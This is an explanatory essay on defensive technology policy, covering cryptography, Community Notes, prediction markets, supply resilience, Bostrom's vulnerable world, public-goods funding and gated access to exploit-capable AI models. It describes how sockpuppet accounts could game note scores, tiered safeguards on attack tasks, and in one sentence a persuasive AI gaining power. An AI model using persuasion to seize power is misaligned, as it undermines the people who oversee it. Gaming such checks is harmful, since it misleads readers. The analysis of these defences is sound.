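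Switching to new cryptography is hardest for the decentralized systems that Buterin most admires. A bank can change its cryptography in one project and then move all its customers. Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts have mostly used elliptic-curve signatures, and no central operator can replace them. The community has to agree on a new system, and then owners have to move their own money. Some owners have lost their keys or died, so thieves could eventually take what they left behind unless the community votes to freeze it. Freezing it would be the sort of collective punishment decision that Buterin says decentralized groups handle badly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that cryptocurrency prices fell sharply during the week of warnings, so investors seem to have noticed the danger.

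Zero-knowledge proofs are in a better position because some kinds need only *hash functions*, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse, though others rely on elliptic curves. Eli Ben-Sasson, who helped to invent the hash-based kind, argued in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) that preparing for quantum computers was urgent. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but hash functions do lack the structure that makes RSA and elliptic curves vulnerable to Shor's method. In the passport example, however, the government would also have to replace its own signatures, and people keep passports for up to ten years.

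In the worst case, which Green set aside, no public-key system survives. Cryptographers call this world Minicrypt. People who already shared a key could still write to each other in secret, but strangers could no longer agree on a key over an open line. They would have to meet first or go through someone they both trusted, such as a government or a large company. Encryption would then depend on central authorities, which d/acc tries to avoid. No published result shows that we live in Minicrypt, and the new standards have so far survived the published attacks.

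Goldwasser argues that the right response is more research and careful disclosure. She supports giving governments and companies time to repair systems before anyone publishes a dangerous discovery, but she distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cryptographic system because it has survived years of open attack, so they have little reason to trust one that nobody may test. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. AI might even help researchers prove how much work an attack must take, which would replace some of the trust with knowledge. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in confidence in the field, though her argument does not depend on it.

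The argument for a pause is that research creates the attack people fear. If the companies turn a theoretical weakness into a practical method and a spy steals it, the attack arrives earlier, while hospitals are still years from switching. In the window model, that widens the gap. Whether a pause helps therefore depends on how soon someone else would make the same discovery. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that others with similar models could too, and this supports Goldwasser's position. But both companies used some of the world's strongest models, so a pause of a year or two could be worthwhile if everyone else is further behind and defenders use the time to switch.

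Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the officials are acting well. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them for its own use. If so, earlier disclosure could have allowed a slower and cheaper switch. He has no evidence that this happened, and nobody without access to classified information can check. Keeping a flaw secret has proved dangerous before. WannaCry spread with a tool widely reported to have leaked from the NSA, which had used the underlying flaw for years before Microsoft learned of it.

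## Protecting public information and essential supplies

A person who writes a misleading post usually has supporters, unlike the thieves who robbed Binance, so a defense against such posts first needs a judgment that both sides will accept. Storms can cut off food, power and communications as easily as enemies can, so protecting these supplies is a different problem.

### How the Community Notes algorithm works

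Users of X write short notes about posts they think are misleading, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. An early version of the program selected notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful, so a large, organized group could push through whatever it liked. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the program's original name, described the method that replaced it. The software predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, as a sum:

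rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The baseline is how readily people in general rate notes as helpful, and leniency is how much more or less readily this person does. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers. The software searches for the numbers that most closely reproduce the recorded ratings, without anyone asking raters about their politics, so people who tend to rate notes the same way end up with similar viewpoints.

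Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Ninety are in camp A, with a viewpoint of +1, and ten are in camp B, with a viewpoint of −1. The baseline is 0.3, and everyone's leniency is 0.

| | Helpful ratings, camp A | Helpful ratings, camp B | Helpful overall | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.2 |
| Second note | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.5 |

For the first note, the average rating is 1 in camp A and 0 in camp B. The software must therefore find a note quality *q* and viewpoint *v* that satisfy 0.3 + *q* + *v* = 1 and 0.3 + *q* − *v* = 0. This gives *q* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.5, so most of camp A's enthusiasm reflects viewpoint. For the second note, the average is 0.8 in both camps, so *v* = 0 and *q* = 0.5. In the 2022 version, a note appeared if its quality was at least 0.40, so X would display only the second note. The 84% rule would have selected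 only the first, which more people liked.

Real ratings never fit this neatly, and often either quality or viewpoint could explain them. Wojcik and colleagues thought showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one, so they made the software penalize large quality scores five times as heavily as large viewpoint scores. As a result, a note gets a high quality score only when viewpoints can't account for its support.

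The quality score measures agreement between camps, not truth. The first note might be accurate and stay hidden because camp B won't accept it, and a note that repeats a mistake both camps make could appear.

Organized groups could also exploit a weakness in the algorithm. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the software treats new raters as neutral until it has enough of their ratings to estimate a viewpoint, and that neutral raters have the most influence on a note's quality score. In the example, 24 accounts with a viewpoint of 0 could raise the first note's score from 0.2 to 0.4 by all rating it helpful. The 2022 version ignored people with fewer than ten ratings and people whose early ratings too often disagreed with the eventual verdict, but an attacker could get around this by first rating plenty of uncontroversial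 notes honestly. AI makes such accounts cheaper to run, and some researchers fear that a very persuasive system could even use persuasion to gain power.

Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose past ratings closely tracked quality. On 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 American election, their system needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the current system's accuracy on widely seen notes. Simulated attacks also changed its scores much less.

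### What the notes achieve

Notes reduce sharing once they appear. In an experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts than people who did not. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026), the largest later study, followed 237,180 posts that users had reposted more than 431 million times. It estimated that a note reduced later reposting by 61.2% on average, with a weaker effect for influential accounts. The 61.2% estimate is probably larger than the experiment's because someone who doesn't repost a claim also keeps it from their own followers.

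Most notes appear too late to prevent many reposts. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while half of a post's reposts happen within 6.25 hours on average. If the rate of reposting halves every 6.25 hours, about 13% of the reposts are still to come when the note appears. Preventing 61% of those would reduce the post's total spread by about 8%, compared with about 31% for a note that appeared at 6.25 hours.

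This may explain why another analysis by Chuai's group, cited in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Notes could greatly reduce reposting after they appear but still have little effect on misinformation overall.

Most Community Notes on X are never displayed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes written between November 2022 and July 2024. X displayed only 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those later disappeared when their status changed. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), the share of notes that succeed has been broadly falling since May 2024. Health notes do no better, as 87.9% of the roughly 30,000 in *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) never got enough ratings for a verdict.

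X has tried to fix this with AI. Since June 2025 it has let outside developers run bots that write notes, and in February 2026 it introduced "collaborative" notes, which its own model, Grok, drafts and then revises after human suggestions. People still decide which notes appear. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) compared human, bot and collaborative notes over the following three months. Raters approved 14.1% of the bots' notes, 9.0% of the human ones and 1.8% of the collaborative ones. The median human note had 23 raters, compared with 12 for a bot's note and five for a collaborative one. AI can supply far more notes, but people still have to read and rate them, and collaborative notes mostly cover posts that nobody else has written notes about.

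Arora and colleagues suggest reusing notes from X on other networks. They searched Bluesky, a rival network that lets anyone run a service for labeling posts, for 340 claims that had received notes on X. At least 140 of the claims had appeared there. Of the 916 matching posts, 438 went up after a helpful note already existed, so a labeling service could have corrected them immediately. Their software costs about $151 per million posts scanned, but about 27% of the matches it proposed were wrong. In one kind of error, it matched a post that complained about "that guy" without naming him to a note that mentioned a celebrity.

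This is close to what Buterin hoped for when he suggested building Community Notes into browsers so that it could cover the whole internet. YouTube, TikTok and Meta have started similar programs. According to Meta's user guide, *Community Notes*, a note appears only if people who disagreed about earlier notes agree that it is helpful.

None of this seems to change the people who post misleading claims. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users whose posts had received a visible note with similar users whose notes never appeared, and found no detectable difference in how much misleading material they posted afterward. This is not a serious failure for d/acc, since the purpose is to protect readers, but raters' workload will not shrink over time.

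### Prediction markets as an early warning

Community Notes can correct a claim about something that has already happened. Buterin favors prediction markets for things that might happen, like the market that warns people about the new virus in his 2042 scenario. Traders in such a market could buy a contract that pays $1 if an outbreak reaches 10,000 cases by a certain date, and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 60 cents, traders put the chance at about 60%. A doctor whose hospital is filling up, and who thinks the chance is 90%, can buy at 60 cents and expect to gain 30 cents per contract. Enough purchases like this push the price up, so the public can learn of the higher risk without having to know or trust the doctor.

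A probability is also easier to act on than a headline. If extra masks and staff would cost a hospital $1 million and save it $5 million in an outbreak, the spending is worthwhile once the chance of an outbreak exceeds 20%.

Prediction markets are less reliable for unlikely disasters. Suppose a pandemic has a 2% chance of happening within a year, but a contract that pays $1 if it happens trades at 5 cents. A trader who bets against the pandemic has to put up 95 cents for the year, and gets back $1 if there is none. The average return is about 3%, no better than a savings account, so the price may stay wrong. Buterin has complained that most large prediction markets pay no interest on traders' money, and paying it would partly solve this problem. Few people trade on obscure questions, so someone who wanted to cause or prevent a panic could also move the price cheaply.

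Buterin's larger worry is how people use prediction markets. In February 2026 he wrote that the markets were "over-converging" on sports betting and short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices, which have "dopamine value" but tell society nothing useful, according to The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* (2026). The two leading companies, Kalshi and Polymarket, handled more than $44 billion in trades in 2025. Buterin is an investor in Polymarket and had previously defended some of its controversial markets.

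The problem comes partly from how prediction markets work. Informed traders can make money only if someone else loses it, and at the moment the losers are mostly gamblers. A company that depends on gamblers has a reason to attract more of them, and little reason to host a market on bird flu that few people would trade on. Buterin proposes replacing the gamblers with people who want insurance. A family could buy contracts that pay out if local food or transport becomes more expensive, and an AI on their own computer would choose the contracts based on their spending. They would lose a little money on average, as people do with any insurance, but would get some protection against higher prices. Their losses would fund better price forecasts, but it is less clear that they would fund forecasts of epidemics or wars.

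### Why Buterin puts supplies ahead of missile defense

Insurance against high food prices doesn't help if there is no food to buy. Buterin prioritizes resilient infrastructure over missile shields because he expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.

The climate scientists Lili Xia, Alan Robock and their colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia would kill about 360 million people directly, and that more than 5 billion could die of hunger afterward. Their estimate supports Buterin's ranking, but for a somewhat different reason, because most of the hunger in their model comes from soot that blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Other scientists think the fires would put much less soot into the upper atmosphere. If they are right, the main threats would be the ones Buterin has in mind, such as a lack of fuel, fertilizer and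 electricity. If Xia and Robock are right, local farms and solar panels would also suffer from the lack of sunlight, and survivors would need large food stores or food that grows without sunlight, such as protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

Missile defense can do little against an attack of that size. In 2025 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop long-range missiles, and they had hit their targets in a little over half of tests. Russia has more than 1,500 nuclear warheads ready to launch at that range. Even if every interceptor hit a warhead, at least 97% of the warheads would get through.

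During the Cold War, critics of civil defense argued that shelters, like missile shields, could make war more likely because leaders who expected their people to survive might be more willing to risk it. The argument is weaker for food stores and batteries, since they protect nobody from the explosions and a government would still lose its cities. Unlike missile interceptors, they are also useful in a hurricane or an ordinary power failure.

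### Power and food without long supply lines

An average American home uses about 29 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. A typical home battery stores 13.5, enough to run the whole house for about 11 hours. A family that powers only a refrigerator, a few lights, phones and an internet router might use 2.5 a day, so the same battery would last more than five days. A few solar panels could keep it charged for as long as the weather was reasonably good. Solar panels without a battery usually don't help in a blackout, because most systems connected to the grid shut down to protect repair crews.

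The battery costs about $15,000 installed in the United States, more than most families can spend to prepare for a rare emergency. The average price of a battery pack fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to about $115 in 2024, or about $1,550 for a battery of this size. Most of the remaining cost is equipment, labor, permits and profit, so governments could lower the price by simplifying the rules.

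People also buy solar power for reasons unrelated to disasters. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, largely because households and businesses wanted to escape expensive and unreliable grid power. Heating is harder to protect, because a house with electric heating could empty a home battery in a few hours. When a winter storm cut off power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas in February 2021, at least 246 people died, many of them from the cold.

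Storing food is much cheaper than storing electricity. About 18 kilograms of rice, which costs perhaps $20 to $40, would give one person 2,100 calories a day for a month, though they would need other foods to stay healthy. The world's grain stores hold enough for about 110 days of consumption, but China owns a large share of them.

A big city cannot realistically grow enough food for its residents. At typical yields, a year's calories for one person take about 500 square meters of potatoes, and London has about 175 square meters of land per resident, including roads and buildings. High yields also depend on fertilizer. About half of the world's people eat food that farmers could not have grown without synthetic nitrogen, which mostly comes from large plants that run on natural gas. Buterin asks only for ways to live "semi-independently" of long international supply chains, which is more achievable.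 For a city, this probably means several months of stored food and good connections to nearby farms.

### Dependence on a single satellite operator

Buterin's example of resilient communications is Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. A user needs only electricity, a clear view of the sky and a terminal that costs a few hundred dollars. Starlink kept much of Ukraine online after Russia invaded in 2022 and damaged cables, phone masts and power stations. By the end of 2025, SpaceX had more than 9,000 satellites in orbit and about 9 million customers in over 150 countries and territories.

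Starlink terminals are scattered across the world, but they all rely on one company, SpaceX. In September 2022, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered a shutdown over part of Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX disputed the report. In July 2025, a software failure took the service down worldwide for about two and a half hours, including at the front in Ukraine.

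Buterin's 2023 essay contains the argument against relying on such a system. He warned that modern technology tends to depend on choke points, whose operators can collect information or exclude people. His examples were mostly about software, but Starlink fits the description at least as well. A supporter of d/acc can rightly reply that Ukraine was still much better off with a service that one man could switch off than with none. That supports having defenses, but it doesn't make Starlink decentralized.

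Solar power also depends heavily on one supplier, since China accounts for more than 80% of each main stage of panel manufacturing. If China stopped exporting panels, new installations would slow, but panels already on roofs, which last 25 years or more, would keep working while other countries built factories. A satellite operator, by contrast, can cut off its customers immediately. The *inverters* that convert a panel's output into household current carry a risk closer to Starlink's, because many connect to their manufacturer over the internet. Reuters reported in 2025 that someone in China had remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024. Buyers can avoid this risk by insisting on inverters that work offline.

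The obvious remedy for satellites is to have more than one operator. If two services each fail 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be down at the same time only 0.01% of the time. The European Union is planning its own network of about 290 satellites, called IRIS², at a cost of roughly €10.6 billion. That would protect European governments against a decision by Musk, but residents of a town would still depend on a distant operator.

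Neighbors can fully control only much more basic systems, such as small battery-powered radios that pass text messages from one to the next. These radios cost around $30 each and work without a company or satellite. They are far too slow for video or ordinary web browsing, but a town could use them to tell people where to find water or a doctor.

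## Who controls the defenses

A town that runs its own message radios can keep communicating if a satellite operator cuts off service. Similarly, two vaccines may work equally well, but if one comes from a published recipe and the other from a single company, different people decide who gets it and at what price. Buterin wants people to be able to copy, check and repair their own defenses. The main argument for a strong central authority instead is that scattered defenders may fail against the worst weapons.

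### Bostrom's case for a stronger center

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

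Nick Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have them. If glass and batteries had been enough, no treaty could have kept the ingredients away from people. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out such an attack whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide, each able to destroy a city.

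The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- Police can't reliably stop individuals or small groups before they act.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together.
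- People's motives vary widely, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

By devastation, Bostrom means at least 15% of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

Stopping the 8,000 would take what Bostrom calls preventive policing. The "freedom tag" that Buterin treats as an extreme comes from this paper. Bostrom estimates that if tagging cost about $140 per person per year, tagging everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world output. Policing within countries would not stop governments from attacking each other, and they might face a weapon that gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first. Bostrom thinks preventing such attacks would require a global authority able to make every state give up the weapon.

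Bostrom does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident it is false. He also says that his remedies could protect despots from rebellion, and that political progress might end if a bad ideology captured a world government. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and worried about relying too much on governance.

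### Buterin's answer

Buterin replied in *Balance of power*, a December 2025 essay. He accepts that more and more people may become able to cause great harm, and that fear of them pushes societies toward a powerful protector. He proposes building defenses that keep pace with the threats and are open to everyone. People who can protect themselves have less reason to hand over power out of fear.

Like defensive accelerationists, Bostrom wants to speed up protective technologies. But he thinks this is not enough where protective technology is much harder to develop than destructive technology, or where attackers keep the advantage even after the technology matures.

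A simple model shows how good the defenses might have to be. Suppose 10,000 people would attack, and the number of successful attacks needed to devastate civilization could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Without defenses, devastation is certain. A defense that stops half of the attacks still leaves a risk of about 92%. Stopping 99% leaves 100 successful attacks and a risk of 50%, and stopping 99.9% leaves a risk of 25%. Bostrom uses similar reasoning to estimate that halving the number of willing attackers would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. The model understates the value of defenses that limit the damage from each attack, as clean air does if it pushes a disease's reproduction number below 1.

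Buterin is right only if every dangerous technology has an affordable defense that arrives in time, enough people adopt it without orders, and publishing it helps defenders more than attackers. Bostrom's remedy is right only if some danger exists that such defenses can't contain, the police can recognize preparations for it, and the people running the system don't become a worse danger themselves. Neither set of conditions clearly holds. Software patches come close to meeting Buterin's, but defenses in biology may not, since one study found that attackers currently have the advantage there.

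Bostrom's and Buterin's plans conflict most directly over laboratory equipment. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that people can't buy their own synthesis machines. Buterin hopes every village will have a machine that makes vaccine doses. If that machine could turn any digital sequence into genetic material, it would be close to the kind Bostrom wants to keep out of private hands. A machine that accepted only approved recipes would be safer, but someone would have to decide which recipes to approve.

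### Spreading technology on purpose

Diffusion is the spread of a technology, including the ability to inspect, change and control it, beyond its maker. Buterin argues that products now spread much further than control over them, so a billion people may use an app that only one company can alter. Know-how used to spread as workers changed jobs and rivals took products apart, but rivals have little to take apart when a program runs on its owner's servers. He worries about this partly because large actors can use their size to grow faster than small ones. *Balance of power* therefore proposes several ways to spread control more widely.

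The mildest approach is to publish designs as open source, so that anyone can use and modify them. A *copyleft* license goes further by requiring anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to share its code on the same terms, so a company can't build on shared work and then close it off.

Governments can also require companies to share. Buterin cites the European Union's rule that new phones must use the same kind of charging port, and China's practice of making foreign firms share technology in return for access to its market. Covid vaccines show why publishing alone may not be enough. Moderna promised in 2020 not to enforce its Covid patents during the pandemic, but it did not teach other manufacturers its methods. Afrigen, a South African company, had to work out its own version, and made small quantities of it in early 2022, more than a year after Moderna's vaccine came into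 use. A rule requiring Moderna to share its know-how might have saved much of that time.

Another method is to make products that work with a company's product without the company's permission, like cheap ink cartridges that fit an expensive printer. The writer Cory Doctorow calls this *adversarial interoperability*. Buterin's idea of building Community Notes into browsers is an example, since readers could see corrections on a social network even if its owner didn't want them. This method requires little from governments beyond not punishing the people who make these products.

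Buterin would also tax products according to how proprietary they are. If a company sold $100 million of security software a year and the tax were 10%, it could pay $10 million or publish the design and pay nothing. This is gentler than forced sharing because the company has a choice, but officials would need to measure how open a product is. A firm might publish the easy 90% of a design and keep secret the part that makes it work.

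Companies may invent less if they have to share the results. A tax reduces that harm because a firm can still pay to keep a very valuable secret. Both policies also conflict somewhat with decentralization, since only a strong government can force a large company to share or collect a tax from it. Buterin can reply that a rule applied equally to everyone gives officials much less power than owning the technology would, although this depends on how much discretion the rule leaves them.

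Forced diffusion is riskier for technologies that help attackers. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, raises the possibility of an "AI danger tax" on companies for the harm their models cause, including models they release as open source. This could conflict with Buterin's tax on secrecy, because a company that published a powerful model would avoid his tax but might owe more for the harm. The two taxes would not conflict for an air filter, which is another reason to judge technologies one at a time.

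### Who pays for a defense that nobody owns

Suppose a better open design for an air filter would cost $5,000 to develop and be worth $2 to each of 10,000 families. The total benefit would be $20,000, but no family will pay $5,000 for a $2 benefit, and each would rather wait for others to pay. A company could develop the design and sell filters, but once the design is public, rivals who paid nothing toward it can sell the same ones. Nielsen says that markets undersupply many kinds of safety for this reason, and that neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved the problem.

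Important open-source software has been underfunded before. In 2014, researchers disclosed a serious flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, free software that encrypted a large share of the web's traffic. The foundation behind OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies pledged nearly $4 million over three years to important open-source projects, but only after the flaw became public.

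Buterin agrees that avoiding central control frustrates many ordinary business models. Some recipients of money from Balvi, his pandemic fund, do run businesses on open designs, but he thinks other important projects need continuing support. His best-known proposal is *quadratic funding*, which he developed with the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl in 2018 and which Gitcoin Grants uses. People give whatever they like, and a matching fund adds money according to a formula:

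total = (√gift₁ + √gift₂ + … + √giftₙ)²

Each row of the table starts with $100 in gifts.

| Gifts | Project receives | Paid by the matching fund |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gifts of $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| 25 gifts of $4 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| 1 gift of $100 | $100 | $0 |

The formula rewards the number of supporters much more than their wealth. It also gives people less reason to leave giving to others. If 100 people have each given $1, another person's dollar raises the total by $201, from $10,000 to $10,201.

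The formula uses square roots because they bring a project to its efficient size, where its last dollar is worth one dollar to all of its supporters together. Let *S* be the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If someone has given an amount *c*, a tiny extra gift raises the project's total by *S*/√*c* times the size of the gift. They therefore keep giving until an extra dollar for the project is worth √*c*/*S* dollars to them. When everyone does this, those values add up to 1, because the square roots add up to *S*. In the air filter example, the families would fund the design even though none of them would have paid for it alone.

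This result assumes an unlimited matching fund. Real funds are limited, so organizers scale the matches down. If the three projects in the table shared a fund of $1,230 instead of the $12,300 needed to pay the matches in full, each would get a tenth of its match, and the first would end up with $1,090 instead of $10,000. Quadratic funding lets many people decide how the fund is divided, but a few rich donors or foundations may still supply the money and decide how much there is.

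Fake accounts are a more serious problem. A dishonest project owner with $100 can split it among 100 accounts, give $1 to their own project from each, and collect $10,000. Proofs of citizenship like the passport system can stop this, but they don't stop the owner from handing $1 each to 100 real friends who donate it to the project.

In 2019, Buterin proposed a partial remedy for collusion in quadratic funding. The original formula squares the sum of the gifts' square roots, so a project receives the gifts plus a bonus for every pair of donors, equal to twice the square root of the product of their gifts. With 100 gifts of $1, there are 4,950 pairs with a bonus of $2 each, or $9,900 in total. Buterin's revised formula reduces the bonus for pairs who often support the same projects. This makes collusion less profitable, but it also penalizes neighbors who honestly agree about what their town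 needs.

Quadratic funding also tends to become a popularity contest. Buterin accepts the common criticism that projects have to spend a lot of effort campaigning, and that apps people see every day get money while the software underneath them gets nothing. This suits defense badly, because good defenses often go unnoticed. Optimism, another network in the Ethereum community, has experts decide which past work deserves a reward. That makes popularity matter less but favors people who know the experts.

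*Deep funding* is his attempt to fix both problems. He thinks people are bad at judging what something is worth to the whole world. In one well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. People do better with narrow comparisons, so deep funding asks jurors which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. The answers form a map of which projects depend on which others, and the map determines how the money is divided. If a wallet program receives $100 and jurors credit 60% of its success to the code it builds on, $60 goes to that code. If they credit a quarter of the code's success to a small library that one volunteer maintains, $15 of the $60 goes to the volunteer, whom few donors would have heard of.

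A large map has too many links for jurors to judge them all, so anyone can submit an AI model that fills in every link. Jurors check a random sample, and the system combines the models in the mixture that best fits the jurors' answers. If the jurors give a project two-thirds of the credit, and one model estimates 75% and another 50%, the best mixture gives the first model twice the weight of the second. Nobody has to trust a single AI company, and bribing a juror affects only a few links. But the models learn to predict jurors' answers, so they will reproduce any mistake that jurors tend to share. Deep funding also only divides money and doesn't raise it, so the families with the air filter would still need someone to provide the $5,000.

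### Startups and government programs

Supporters of the broader def/acc approach are less concerned about who owns a defense. The incubator Entrepreneur First, for example, has an option to invest $250,000 in each new company in its program, which gives it a reason to choose products that people will pay for. Startups can hire quickly, improve a product and answer the phone when it fails, which a hospital may value more than access to the source code.

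The same incentives limit what startups will build. If one company in 20 succeeds, the investor needs $5 million back from that one to break even. Software that protects banks could earn that much, but a free vaccine recipe could not. A successful founder may also sell the company to a larger one, so a program that begins with many small defenders can end with a few big owners. That outcome is a failure under d/acc but not under def/acc.

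Governments can fund defenses that have no paying customers, and they can choose whether the results are open. DARPA, an American military agency, funded the AI Cyber Challenge and had the finalists release their systems as open source, so any programmer can use them. The American government also spent nearly $1 billion on developing Moderna's Covid vaccine, but the company kept the manufacturing know-how. Control of a publicly funded defense therefore depends on the terms of the contract.

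Government support can also disappear. In August 2025 the American health department canceled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million after its leadership turned against the technology. Projects with published designs are easier for another country or charity to continue, but charities, and especially networks of small donors, would struggle to replace that much money.

### Giving vetted defenders the strongest models first

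In 2026 AI companies controlled access to a powerful defensive tool. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

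OpenAI chose wider access and, a week later, offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, to the most thoroughly verified users in its own program, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI hoped to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, Botcrawl reported in *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*.

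In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a newspaper report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reports that CISA, the American agency responsible for protecting the country's civilian networks, got full access only that month. A private bank already had it two months earlier.

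Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules.

| Level | Who can apply | Permitted work | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws, responding to attacks | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized test attacks, including writing working exploits | 75 |
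| Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems such as power grids | The highest-risk test attacks | 25 |

OpenAI split its Daybreak program into Blue and Red tiers in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In November it released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small number of approved customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) explained the concern that the model could greatly strengthen attacks if the wrong people got it.

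The case for restricted release is that a head start lets defenders repair flaws before attackers can find them. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. If organizations repair half of the remaining flaws every 55 days, as Verizon's figures suggested, about 10% would still be open after six months and 1% after a year. That head start is long enough to matter, provided that repairs are available and organizations install them.

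Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, found that attackers had exploited only two of 300 flaws publicly credited to Anthropic or its partners. The low rate is consistent with a successful head start, but it is weak evidence that the program made the difference, because attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws anyway.

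The restrictions also seem to separate users as intended. In a test of 50 attack tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards stopped all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users with Defense Access, and none for users with Red Team Access, for whom the model completed 34. The test did not measure whether the screening keeps attackers from getting Red Team Access.

The case against restricting access is that it excludes people who need the tools. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) argues that large companies have the resources to qualify as trusted customers, while the volunteers who maintain the open-source code their products depend on don't. Those volunteers then receive large numbers of reports from other people's AI tools. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the strongest tools, but by June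 it had given access to only about 200 organizations.

The companies have partly answered this. Independent maintainers can now apply for Defense Access with a photo ID and a paid account, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. The company also began running the model inside security products that give customers a suggested repair or an alert without letting them prompt the model directly. This cleverly spreads protection while withholding the means of attack, but it is also a clear case of what *Balance of power* warns about, because customers can't inspect or change the product.

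Some attackers don't need the restricted models. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes findings by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that recent attacks by AI agents used familiar weaknesses and common tools. Attackers could work faster and more persistently than before, using cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These findings weaken the case for restriction as a general defense, since a hospital with old software is in danger from models that anyone can download. Restriction could still be useful, because the strongest models can find flaws that nobody knows about, while the attacks studied used only known weaknesses.

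A supporter of d/acc could reasonably accept giving defenders a short head start with a tool that is equally useful for attack, but permanent restriction is harder to accept. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it reviews every application for Specialized Access with the American government. A foreign power company that wants this access to test its own grid therefore depends on the approval of a company and a government that its country's citizens didn't elect.

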